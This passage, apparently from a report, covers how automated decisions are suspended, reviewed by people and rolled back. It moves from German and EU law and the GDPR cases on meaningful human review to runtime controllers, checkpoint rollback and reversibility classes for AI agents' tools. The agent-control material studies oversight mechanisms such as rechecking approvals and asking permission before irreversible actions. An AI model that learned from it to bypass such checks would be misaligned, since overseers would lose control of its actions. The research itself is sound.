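An authority could use the last exception to escape the rule, so except in emergencies it must give written reasons why the decision cannot wait. In all these cases, the person can ask a court to order or restore the suspension. If the authority has already acted on the decision, the court can order it to undo what it did. Taxpayers normally have to pay first, because otherwise anyone could delay a tax bill by objecting to it. But the authority should suspend the demand if there are serious doubts that it is lawful, or if paying would cause undue hardship that no overriding public interest requires.

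The current German text (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 2026) adds an exception for third-party challenges to federal transport routes and mobile networks. Under the same text, a court weighing the consequences of letting certain large projects go ahead should normally suspend only the measures that threaten irreversible harm. For instance, it might forbid the felling of a wood but let surveying continue.

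Section 80 protects people from losing something they already have. Someone whose first application for a permit fails gains nothing from suspending the refusal and has to ask the court for a provisional order instead. The code also lets people go to court, normally after three months, if an authority fails without good reason to decide an objection or application within a reasonable time.

### Suspending systems that run a city

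Some automated systems affect many people without sending anyone a decision to object to. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes a procedure for suspending the software that controls power grids, heating and traffic lights. Any resident could request a suspension, and who could order it would depend on how long it would last.

| Level | Who orders it | When | Maximum length |
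|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Duty engineer | There is an immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2 | Designated municipal controller | Measures of fairness, accessibility or service quality cross their thresholds | 72 hours |
| 3 | Standing civic board with community representatives | The effects are material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

One threshold concerns unequal harm. For power cuts, Mushkani compares the share of needed electricity that a protected group loses with the share that everyone else loses:

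*disparity = (group's lost electricity ÷ group's demand) ÷ (others' lost electricity ÷ others' demand)*

The suggested threshold is 1.2, which a group would just reach if it lost 6% of the electricity it needs while everyone else lost 5%. Other suggested thresholds are a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 per hour and 30 minutes of lost accessibility within 24 hours. Mushkani offers these numbers as illustrations and wants each city to set its own.

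During a suspension, the city may use only a fallback it has already tested. For power, it rotates cuts among neighbourhoods, limits the disparity between them, and exempts clinics and lifts. Heating keeps occupied buildings between 20 and 24°C. Traffic lights follow a fixed timetable that lets pedestrians cross in every cycle.

Mushkani simulated one case of each kind. All the data were synthetic, so the results show how the fallbacks behave in the model and are not forecasts for any real city.

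| Simulation | What improved | What it cost |
|---|---|---|
| Power cuts over one day | Protected customers lost 14.22 MWh instead of 49.72 | Other customers lost 62.29 MWh instead of 26.78 |
| Heating in a community centre on a cold day | Older visitors avoided two hours of discomfort | 77 kWh more energy, about 1.1% |
| Traffic lights at 16 junctions | The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds | The mean vehicle delay rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds |

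In the power simulation, disparity fell from 5.61 to 0.69 and the total shortfall stayed the same. Mushkani describes the efficiency losses across the three cases as limited, but customers outside the protected group lost more than twice as much electricity as before. The suspension therefore shifted losses to other residents, which may well be fair, since the protected customers had medical or accessibility needs.

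The simulations tested the fallbacks but not the people who would have to order them. No board had to meet at short notice or decide whether a sensor was faulty. Mushkani sets time limits but does not say what should happen if they expire before the review is finished.

### Approvals that go stale

New facts can also make a suspension necessary after someone has properly approved an action. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that is allowed to approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. The agent approves a claim for $4,800, but before the payment goes out, a revised estimate raises the loss to $7,200, which requires senior approval. The agent's approval was valid at the time but is now stale.

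The proposed controller separates the *approval*, a recorded decision by a person or an authorised agent, from the *allowance*, the permission to carry it out. It records everything the approval depended on, including the amount, the evidence, the approver's authority and the version of the rules. When any of these changes, the controller withdraws the allowance, holds the payment and assesses the case again. If the estimate later falls back to $4,800, the old allowance stays withdrawn and the case needs a new decision. The controller checks the allowance again immediately before payment, and no new information may enter its log between that check and the payment.

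While the payment is on hold, the policyholder waits for money. If only the extra $2,400 is in doubt, the insurer could reduce the harm by paying the original $4,800 at once, provided its rules allow partial payments.

Bhadane and colleagues tested the design by replaying 42 scripted cases, 27 with faults and 15 without. They compared it with a controller that checks each action only once. In 15 cases, an approval later became invalid. The simpler controller let all 15 actions go ahead. The proposed controller identified all 15 and held 14 before they went out. In the remaining case, the facts changed after the action went out but before it took full effect, so the controller could only compensate for it.

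The additional checks made more work for people. Of 43 proposed actions, the new controller sent 14 to a person, while the simpler one sent five. The new controller also held one of the 15 faultless cases because the amount had changed, even though it was still within the same approval limit.

A controller that reacted to every change would cause more needless holds. In five extra cases full of irrelevant events, a version that did this withdrew five valid allowances, while the version that tracked only relevant facts withdrew none. But tracking only relevant facts will let a stale approval through if the designers forget to list a fact that matters.

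Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge that their replay can establish little. They wrote the cases and the rules themselves, used no live agent and chose a comparison system that could not recheck anything. They also acknowledge that a system that checks the rules just before acting could catch many of the same changes. In the insurance example, comparing the current amount with the $5,000 limit at the moment of payment would be enough. The replay shows that the design does what they specified, but not how often approvals become outdated in real firms or whether staff could cope with the extra reviews.

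### Suspending or withdrawing a system under the AI Act

The suspension required by the EU's AI Act applies to the whole system. Under paragraph 5 on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use a high-risk system must monitor it. If they have reason to think that it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use without waiting for proof of harm. They must also inform the supplier and the market surveillance authority without undue delay.

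Separately, the supplier must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system, as appropriate, if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, according to the European Commission's *Article 20* page. Withdrawing a system keeps it from reaching new users, while recalling it also takes it away from those who already have it. If the system presents a risk, the supplier must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. The Act's high-risk rules, including both duties, do not apply before December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* and *Article 20* pages.

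Article 26 does not specify what should replace a suspended system. If a welfare office switches off the program that assesses applications, it can have staff assess them, pay applicants provisionally or leave the applications waiting. All three would comply with the duty to suspend, but the last would put the whole burden on applicants. Neither article requires anyone to reopen decisions the system has already made.

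## Reviewing a decision, leaving it alone and recording why

A person who reviews an automated decision often finds nothing to correct. She leaves it alone and records why, and her organisation may then say that a human made the decision. How true that is depends on what would have happened without her. A fraud flag has no effect until someone acts on it, so an investigator who dismisses it prevents it from taking effect. A benefit cut that runs by default goes ahead whether or not a caseworker looks at it, and a caseworker who lets it run has not cancelled it.

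### Dismissing an output

A bank's program flags a customer's €9,000 transfer to a car dealer and recommends freezing her account. The investigator sees that she rang the bank about the car the day before, so he closes the flag with a note. This neutralises the output in the full sense, because the freeze never happens. A benefits officer does the same when she declines to impose a sanction that a program recommends.

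The customer would have fared just as well if nobody had opened the flag. With the note, though, the bank can tell a flag that someone judged from one that nobody read. The note also saves the next investigator from starting again and helps the bank find out which harmless transfers its program flags.

Some flags have effects even when nobody acts on them. The bank's program might raise a customer's risk score with every flag, even a dismissed one, and another program might then refuse her a credit card. The Dutch data protection authority accepted in its advice that public bodies may select people for checks automatically without a special law, once they have investigated and dealt with the risk of discrimination (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). It added in a letter that significant consequences may begin only after meaningful human intervention, and that the selection itself may not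 automatically have other significant consequences (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025). Under these conditions, an investigator at the bank would have to remove the flag from the risk score as well as close it.

Dismissing an output can also be a mistake. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact, and a doctor who dismisses a correct warning leaves the patient with a dangerous prescription. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed the research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of such alerts. Those figures are 20 years old and are little guide to newer software, but they show that the doctors felt free to disagree.

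Dismissal rates don't show whether the doctors were right. If 50 of 1,000 alerts concern real dangers and doctors dismiss 900, they may have heeded all 50, or they may have dismissed 45 of them by clicking through everything at the same rate. The dismissal rate is 90% either way. To tell careful doctors from careless ones, a hospital has to compare a sample of dismissed alerts with the patients' files.

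### The argument for letting a decision run

A benefits office's program finds that a claimant earns too much and schedules his housing benefit to stop at 6 p.m. on Friday. A caseworker reads the file on Thursday, agrees and leaves the stop in place. On Saturday he has no benefit, exactly as if she had been on holiday. The most that the office can claim is that the decision now rests on her judgement instead of the program's. The argument for that claim has five premises:

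1. She could have stopped the decision.
2. She knew enough to judge it.
3. She had time to judge it.
4. She considered this particular case.
5. She recorded her reason before the decision took effect.

Therefore, her judgement has replaced the program's output as the ground of the decision.

This argument has some merit. An editor who reads tomorrow's front page and lets it go to press has decided to publish it, even though it would have been printed without him. But each of the argument's premises is harder to meet in practice than to state.

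A person may have formal authority to stop an automated decision but be unable to use it in practice. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the hypothetical example of a manager who receives an automatic email about an underperforming employee. He sees that the program has linked the alert to the wrong person, but nobody has told him how to change it. Even someone who really can stop a decision doesn't thereby become its author. A neighbour who could have stopped an illegal demolition by calling the police did not decide to demolish the house. The caseworker differs from the neighbour only if deciding is her job.

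*Knowledge.* If the caseworker sees only the figures that the program used, she can check its arithmetic but not whether the employer reported somebody else's wages. If so, she will reach the same wrong result as the program. The Dutch draft therefore includes the question of whether reviewers can consider facts that the program lacks. In one example, a program marks a warehouse worker as underperforming because he clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment.

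The premise that the reviewer has enough time is the easiest to check. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a person who must oversee decisions on 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long. She would have to read and analyse 21 pages a minute.

*Consideration.* A caseworker can look at a file for 20 minutes without seriously considering that the program might be wrong. Nobody can see this from outside, so the Dutch draft suggests slipping deliberately false outputs into the work and checking whether reviewers catch them. If a caseworker lets all of them through, her notes on the genuine cases deserve little trust. If she catches nine out of ten, she can evidently disagree with the program, though that doesn't prove she was paying attention on any given day.

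The caseworker may decide within two seconds to trust the program and then spend five minutes composing a justification, and a timestamp on the recorded reason cannot show that this happened. The timestamp does prevent the office from inventing a better reason after the claimant appeals, and the recorded reason gives the claimant something definite to challenge. A reason written before an appeal is therefore more useful as a constraint on the office than as evidence of what the caseworker was thinking.

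### Whose decision it is

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow when "ground" means cause. Baum and Laux hold that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the individual output, unless the output can't go ahead without the person's sign-off.

They add that a person who watches without intervening still certifies the output and would have prevented a defective one. Much of the effectiveness of oversight comes from this. A working smoke alarm likewise makes a house safer on a night without a fire, although the night would have passed the same way without it.

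The conclusion is more defensible if "ground" means the reason the office relies on to justify the decision. A reviewer can test this by removing the program's output from the file and checking whether the rest still supports stopping the benefit. If the caseworker read the payslips and they show earnings above the limit, the file still supports the decision, even if the program later turns out to have a bug. A note saying only that the program's figure looked plausible would not support it once that figure is removed.

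When the file passes this test, we can fairly say that a human judgement has replaced the machine's. The claimant has still lost the same money on the same day, but he now has a person who must answer for the decision and reasons he can contest. "Confirmation" describes this better than "neutralisation", which suggests relief that he hasn't had.

Critics think that even "confirmation" is often too generous a word. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, uses the term "quasi-automation" for processes that include people as little more than a rubber stamp. One of his cases, which the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens also cites, is the moderation of posts that a large social network's algorithm had flagged. The moderators were badly paid and typically had a few seconds for each post. Wagner concluded that they were employed partly to suggest human agency where there was very little.

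*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about who takes the blame when an automated system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who absorbs the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. If the benefits program has misread wages for a year, the caseworker's name is on every stop. She didn't choose the program or set her own workload, but the office can point out that she reviewed each case and left it alone.

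Baum and Laux can reply that such a caseworker was never an overseer in their sense, because nobody had equipped her to intervene. Although that settles what to call her, the office, which keeps the records, still has an incentive to describe her as more than a rubber stamp.

The incentive is partly legal. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on three Dutch rulings about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, Metikoš (2023) criticises the Amsterdam Court of Appeal for limiting the GDPR's right to information about an algorithm's logic to fully automated decisions. On that reading, once a caseworker's review counts as meaningful, the claimant can no longer use this right to find out how the program weighed his wages, even if the program largely determined the decision. Metikoš prefers the reading of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for such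 information although the decision was not fully automated.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, calls a related danger "compliance washing", where organisations put complying with the rules ahead of protecting people. She proposes that organisations always tell people that a program was involved, how much a human contributed and how the two interacted. This remedy is sensible because organisations would then gain less by exaggerating the human's part.

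### How European courts and regulators draw the line

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely" on automated processing, so courts applying it have had to decide how much weight to give human involvement. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

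The Court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would escape the rules, and the applicant could get no explanation from the bank, which generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

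Having a bank employee at the end of the process therefore does not settle the matter. But the judgment leaves a hard question open, because the Court did not examine how any employee had reviewed a score. An agreement rate close to 100% is only a warning sign, since a careful reviewer will also agree with an accurate program nearly every time, and differs from a careless one in how they handle a wrong score.

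The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the role of human reviewers in a case where Uber had deactivated four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then took the final step. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond those the software supplied.

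In April 2023 the court nevertheless held that three of the deactivations were solely automated, overturning the lower court on this point. Uber had not explained how the two employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. The court described the reviews as "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court, a set of barristers' chambers. It found actual human intervention plausible enough in the remaining case, because Uber had interviewed the driver before deactivating the account.

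Two reviewers and a written protocol therefore counted for less than one conversation. If Uber's staff did study the three files carefully, the company failed to show it, and a proper record of each review might have changed the result.

A much larger case against Uber involved no human reviewers. In August 2026 the Dutch regulator fined the company €824.99 million for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system blocked drivers temporarily for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently if their ratings stayed low, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which passed on the drivers' complaints, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has ended the practice and appealed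 the fine.

*Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, said a human should have reviewed the decisions *first*. If a driver is blocked on Monday and nobody reads the file until Thursday, the driver has already lost three days' income.

Between no review and a good one, organisations have to rely on the regulators' tests. The AEPD asks about four things:

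- *Competence*: whether the person has the authority to change the outcome. A prison officer who must carry out a judge's parole decision has no say over the predicted risk of reoffending that went into it.
- *Preparation*: whether she can evaluate the decision and knows the system's limits.
- *Independence and diligence*: whether anyone puts pressure on her not to disagree, for instance by capping the number of decisions she may dispute, and whether she does the work properly.
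- *Means*: whether she can step in before the decision applies, with the information, tools and time she needs.

The Dutch draft covers similar topics and adds some blunter questions, such as whether the reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm and how often they go against it. The authority published the final version in July 2025, according to the Dutch government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (Digital Government, 2025).

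Neither the AEPD's test nor the Dutch draft sets a minimum review time or override rate. That is probably wise, because a reviewer could meet an override quota by rejecting decisions at random. The tests are useful for checking whether a reviewer has enough power, knowledge and time, which an outsider can assess by reading the job description and timing the work. They are less useful for checking whether the reviewer considered a particular case, so the organisation needs a record of that.

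### What the record should contain

If a reviewer leaves a decision unchanged and records nothing, outsiders cannot tell that a review took place. In its response to the Dutch data protection authority, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority, lists this among the regulator's concerns about its selection of people for checks: meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or the Belastingdienst had not yet been able to demonstrate that it did.

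The following fields cover the weaknesses that the courts and regulators found, and those in the five premises above.

| Field | What the reviewer writes | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The exact decision or flag, the program's version, and what happens by default | Doubt about what she reviewed |
| Reviewer | Her name, role and power to change the outcome | Authority that exists only on paper |
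| Times | When she opened and closed the file, and when the first effect is due | Reasons that someone adds afterwards |
| Evidence | What she read, including anything the program lacked | Repeating the program's errors |
| The person's side | What he said, or why she did not ask | The silence that counted against Uber |
| Reason | The facts that justify leaving the output alone, without relying on the output itself | Deference to the program |
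| Doubts | The best point on the other side, and what would change her mind | A conclusion she reached before looking |
| Follow-up | What happens to the flag or score, and when to look again | Flags that go on having effects |

In the housing benefit case, a good record could be this short:

> Program version 3.2 issued a housing benefit stop that takes effect on Friday at 6 p.m. unless cancelled. Caseworker R. Okafor, who can cancel stops, had the file open on Thursday from 10.05 to 10.31. The program counted monthly wages of £1,940, and the limit is £1,500. The claimant wrote that £600 of this was a one-off bonus, which would put him under the limit. His last three payslips, which the program does not receive, all show the £600, and he agreed by phone at 10.20 that he gets it every month. Okafor left the stop in place. The case should be checked again if next month's payslip omits the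 £600.

A worthless one looks like this:

> Reviewed Friday 6.40 p.m. Output appears correct. No action required.

The worthless record names nobody, cites no evidence and was written 40 minutes after the benefit stopped. It would fit any case in the office, including one in which the program had mixed up two claimants. Okafor's record passes the deletion test, because the payslips justify the stop without the program. The claimant can also see from it exactly what he would have to disprove.

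Caseworkers need to show some restraint when they request information to fill in the field for the person's side. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that a request for more information can itself weigh heavily on the person who receives it. A caseworker who can settle the matter from the payslips has no reason to demand six months of bank statements.

Okafor spent 26 minutes on this file, a rate of about 18 in an eight-hour day. If the office gives her 60 a day, it will get a few records like hers and many like the other one. It would do better to choose the cases that most need a person, review those properly and admit that the rest are automated. The automated decisions then need the legal basis and safeguards that Article 22 requires, which empty review notes would help the office avoid.

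### When only disagreement needs a reason

When reviewers must give a reason only for departing from the program, agreeing with it takes less work than disagreeing. Many organisations would find this rule natural, because reviewers normally agree and filling in a form each time seems wasteful.

Suppose a caseworker reviews 60 files a day and can accept an output with one click but must fill in a ten-minute form to reject it. She has doubts about six files. Rejecting all six would take her an hour, so she rejects the two she is certain about and accepts the other four. The office sees an override rate of about 3% and may conclude that its program is very accurate. If it retrains the program on the reviewed decisions, it will include the four doubtful ones as correct answers. The files also contain no reasons for those four decisions, which are the ones a claimant is most likely to need explained.

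Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into profiles, and the system put this kind of pressure on staff. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens draws on a study by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska (2022), *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*. According to the staff handbook, the system recorded any change staff made, such as a correction to the data. One adviser from the pilot recalled that a trainer who had helped design the tool warned staff not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it" and they would "have to explain themselves".

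Staff feared that they would suffer for mistakes, so they rarely went against the algorithm. The warning is one person's recollection, and the Dutch regulator says it only partly explains the low number of corrections. Some of the profiles will have been right. Still, correcting a wrong profile left an adviser with a change on record to explain, and accepting it did not.

Under the Dutch draft, reviewers should be able to justify accepting an output as well as rejecting it. But if every acceptance needs a paragraph, reviewers will soon be pasting the same one. As a compromise, the office can pick one file in ten at random and require a full reason for the decision, whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the output. The caseworker with 60 files would then spend an hour a day on six forms, and she couldn't save time on those files by agreeing with the output. To keep the program from influencing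 her decision, the office can have her write down her own before she sees the output, which the draft calls "cognitive forcing".

On the other 54 files, rejecting should take no more effort than accepting. The draft notes that monitoring reviewers can make them less willing to question the algorithm, so the office also has to be careful how it uses what it collects. If managers study only the rejections, staff will learn the same lesson as in Poland, even if the form requires equal effort for both choices.

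## Restoring the state that existed before

Once a decision has taken effect, the most direct remedy is a rollback, which puts things back as they were. How well it works depends mostly on what the organisation recorded before anything went wrong.

### Rolling back a database

Suppose a bug in an insurer's renewal program cancels 4,000 home insurance policies at 2 a.m. Staff notice at 10 a.m., after making 600 other changes to the same database, such as updating addresses and adding new policies. A rollback takes five steps, and the insurer must have done the first two before the cancellations.

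1. *Record the prior state.* The insurer copies the whole database every midnight. Engineers call such a copy a snapshot, or a checkpoint if a process can resume from it.
2. *Log each change.* The database adds every change to a log, an ordered list that gives the time, the record, the old value and the new one. It normally writes the log entry first and changes the data afterwards, so a crash cannot leave a change without an entry.
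3. *Find out what has really taken effect.* Staff read the log to see which cancellations the database completed. The renewal program's own report is not enough, because the program may have crashed between sending a command and noting the result. Staff also look for effects outside the database, such as letters and refunds.
4. *Restore.* Staff can load the midnight copy and replay the log up to 1:59 a.m., which removes the cancellations but also the 600 later changes. Or they can write the old value back into each of the 4,000 records and leave the rest alone. In that case they have to look at any customer whose situation has changed since. Someone who found herself uninsured at 9 a.m. and bought a new policy would otherwise end up with two.
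5. *Verify.* Staff check that the 4,000 policies are active again and that the 600 later changes are still there. If they checked only the policies, they could miss a rollback that wiped out the morning's work.

### Rolling back an AI agent

An AI agent changes files and accounts, and it also keeps a record of the conversation, which it uses to work out its next step. A rollback that restores only the files leaves this record out of date. If the agent created a folder and the rollback removed it, the agent may keep trying to save documents there.

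*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the environment and the conversation before each action. A second AI model reviews the run when the agent asks for help or after a set number of steps, and more often if it has seen signs of trouble. If it decides on a rollback, the system looks for the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle is absent. Suppose an agent deletes a column from a spreadsheet at step 12 and finds at step 30 that it needs the column. The system should restore the checkpoint from just before step 12, because the column would still be missing at step 29 and going back to the start would discard eleven good steps.

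The agent's notes are stored outside the checkpoints, so it can keep what it has learned after a rollback. It should keep notes that are still true, such as "The report needs this column", and remove those that may no longer be true, such as "The summary is finished". In tests on three benchmarks, the method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. It depends on restoring the environment, which is much easier in a benchmark than in a company, where customers may already have read an email the agent sent.

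Users also change their minds while an agent is working. In *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026), the agent goes back to just before the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction. In one simulation, a user planning an event switches from an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue. The agent keeps its first eight steps, compensates for one action and makes a new plan from there.

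Zhai and colleagues compared several policies across 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3. Going back to the earliest action that conflicted with a new instruction discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, while restarting from scratch discarded 11.41. The quality of the results was about the same, at 3.07 and 3.17 out of 5 respectively. But going back selectively did not save computation, since it processed about 17% more text, counting the model's checks of earlier actions against the new instruction. All the tools were simulated, so the runs did not test whether real actions, such as paying a restaurant deposit, could be undone.

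### What exact restoration requires

*Can You Undo It?* gives three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

- Someone has recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever took the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The insurer meets the first two for all 4,000 policies but fails the third for every customer who has opened a cancellation letter. Reinstating the policy is only part of the remedy for those customers.

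The paper derives five "Reversibility Classes" from these requirements and applies them to 536 tools that AI agents can use. The tools come from 20 software packages built on MCP, a standard for connecting agents to other programs.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
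| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded state; all three requirements hold | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosed secrets or data destroyed for good | Never act without authorisation | 115 (21.5%) |

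Of the 203 tools that change anything, 57% are irreversible by this count and only 15% are restorable. An organisation can sometimes make an edit restorable that would otherwise count as irreversible, by saving a copy of the private file before every edit and confirming that the copy exists. A backup cannot undo a disclosure, because the recipient still knows what she read.

The labels are open to dispute. Shaad Sufi, one of the paper's two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the original label for 75, was higher for 67 and lower for six. The sample contained all 31 tools labelled restorable, but he put only two tools in that class. An AI system had proposed most of his ratings, and he approved those in batches, so his review was not an independent check.

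The disagreements were about questions such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who could repair it. They matter in practice because, under the suggested rules, an agent may use a restorable tool without asking but needs permission or an approved budget for a compensable one. If a reviewer moves nearly all the restorable tools to a higher class, the agent has to stop and ask far more often.

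A tool's name often doesn't show which class it belongs to. In tests of particular versions of Chromium, Firefox and Safari, reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored unsaved text in an editor with formatting.

### Counting tools and counting actions

Anthropic's study of how people use agents gives a much lower figure for irreversible actions than 21.5%. It sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers' software. Only 0.8% of the calls, such as those sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

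*Can You Undo It?* counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it, while Anthropic's figure counts every use. If an agent with three tools reads files 60 times, edits them 15 times and sends one message, a third of its tools are irreversible, but only one of its 76 actions is. Almost half of the calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where agents repeatedly read and edit files.

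The criteria differ as well. The registry generally labels a tool by the broadest effect it can have, so a command that can write anything to a database counts as irreversible even if someone uses it to correct a spelling. Anthropic had its model Claude judge each call in context. Claude could not always tell a real action from a simulated one, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying conversations to check, so the figure is a rough estimate. Even at this low rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take eight irreversible actions daily.

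Zhai and colleagues define a "reversibility ratio" that counts tools too:

*reversibility ratio = available tools that change nothing or that the agent can exactly undo ÷ all available tools*

For the 536 tools above, the nearest equivalent is (333 + 31) ÷ 536, or 0.68. Zhai and colleagues infer that in a run of *n* actions, an average of at least (1 − ratio) × *n* will bring an unavoidable cost if the user's wishes change. With a ratio of 0.68, that is at least 32 actions in every 100. The inference holds only if agents use the costly tools at least as often as the others, and Anthropic's sample suggests that they use the irreversible ones far less. The ratio is still useful for comparing toolkits before an agent starts work, but not for predicting how many costly actions the agent will take.

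Once an agent has sent a message or settled a payment, a better model cannot make the action reversible. It helps to use different tools, such as an email program that holds each message for ten minutes before sending it, or to plan the task so that the irreversible steps come last.

### Restoring over a colleague's work

Even when the prior state is on record, restoring it can destroy later changes. *Can You Undo It?* tests this with a file that an agent edits and a colleague may edit afterwards. It compares three ways of undoing the agent's edit: restoring the whole saved file, restoring it only if nobody has changed the file since the agent did, and merging. The merge compares the saved file, the agent's version and the current one, and tries to remove only the agent's changes.

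| What the colleague did | Restore the saved file | Restore only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit | Undoes the agent's edit |
| Edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Undoes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| Edited the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file as it is | Leaves the file as it is |

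Each result was the same for all four versions of the file. When a method leaves the file unchanged, the agent's mistake remains and a person has to fix it, but nobody has lost anything.

The tests with Git, the version control system most programmers use, revealed a worse error. Git stores each saved version as a "commit", and a common way to undo the latest one is to go back one commit. If a colleague has made a commit since the agent's, this removes the colleague's commit from the history and leaves the agent's in place. In the test, the colleague's file was still on the disk, so the work was recoverable. A simple check that the latest commit was the agent's prevented the error.

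In SQLite, a small database system, the agent created a table, and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo the agent's action also deleted that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the states before and after would have reported a perfect rollback.

In another SQLite test, an agent changed a single value. The database completed the change before it replied to the agent, so the built-in rollback command, which cancels only unfinished transactions, could not undo it. A conditional command restored the old value if the record still held the agent's value. If someone had changed the record in the meantime, the command left the newer value in place.

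These were small artificial cases chosen to test particular claims, and the edits came one after another. They show how a rollback can go wrong, but they don't measure how often it does.

### When the confirmation gets lost

Finding out what has taken effect is hardest when the network fails. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge $1,200 for a subscription. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation reaches the agent. The agent gets only a timeout error, which it would also get if the request had never arrived. Trying again may charge the customer twice, while giving up may let the subscription lapse.

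An idempotency key solves this problem. It is a label that the agent attaches to the request, such as "subscription 99, March renewal". The service records the labels it has handled, and if one comes in again, it returns the earlier result instead of charging again.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measures how agents cope with lost confirmations. Despite its name, it mostly tests whether an agent can still finish a task correctly after a fault, without doing anything twice. The benchmark contains 36 tasks in eight areas, including payments, messaging and cloud services, and the main study used 12 tasks held back for testing. The study compared 2,880 pairs of attempts, each pair at the same task under the same conditions, with one attempt undisturbed and the other subject to a lost confirmation.

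Sah and colleagues found that the agents succeeded in 83.54% of runs without a fault. Among the pairs in which the run without a fault succeeded, the agents completed 46.72% of the runs with a fault. With naive retry, which repeats a failed request up to three times, 53.33% of the runs with a fault produced a duplicate effect, such as a second charge.

The main study used two small models, Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (about 3 billion), which are far weaker than the models companies now use as agents. But two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, did no better. They succeeded in about 80% of undisturbed runs, but under naive retry each recovered in only 21% or 22% of the tasks it could otherwise do. Naive retry follows a fixed rule, so a more capable model has little chance to prevent the second charge.

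Only three of the 12 services recognised keys, but on those three, agents with keys recovered every time. Over all 12 tasks, recovery was 53.49% with keys and 42.77% without, a difference that could be due to chance with so few tasks. Sah and colleagues then made every service recognise keys and reran the newer models. Recovery rose from 33% to 97%, and the duplicates disappeared. The remedy therefore depends mainly on the companies that run the services, and an agent's developer can't provide it alone.

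UndoBench computes each key from the task and the contents of the request, so two identical requests within a task count as one. A traveller who asks an agent for two identical train tickets in separate requests might get only one ticket.

Recovery depends heavily on when the fault occurs. If the request fails before the service has changed anything, repeating it is safe, and the newer models recovered with naive retry in 78% of the tasks they could otherwise do. If the service stops halfway through a change with several parts, repeating the request is useless. On the four tasks where Sah and colleagues could test this, neither naive retry nor keys recovered a single run. Checking the current state before retrying recovered 26% of runs, all in one cloud task where the agent could see which part was already in place. In a Git task, a leftover lock file blocked every further command, and the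 agent had no permitted way to remove it. The study did not try sagas, in which each step comes with a compensating action, because the tasks had no such actions prepared.

### Looking for a way back before acting

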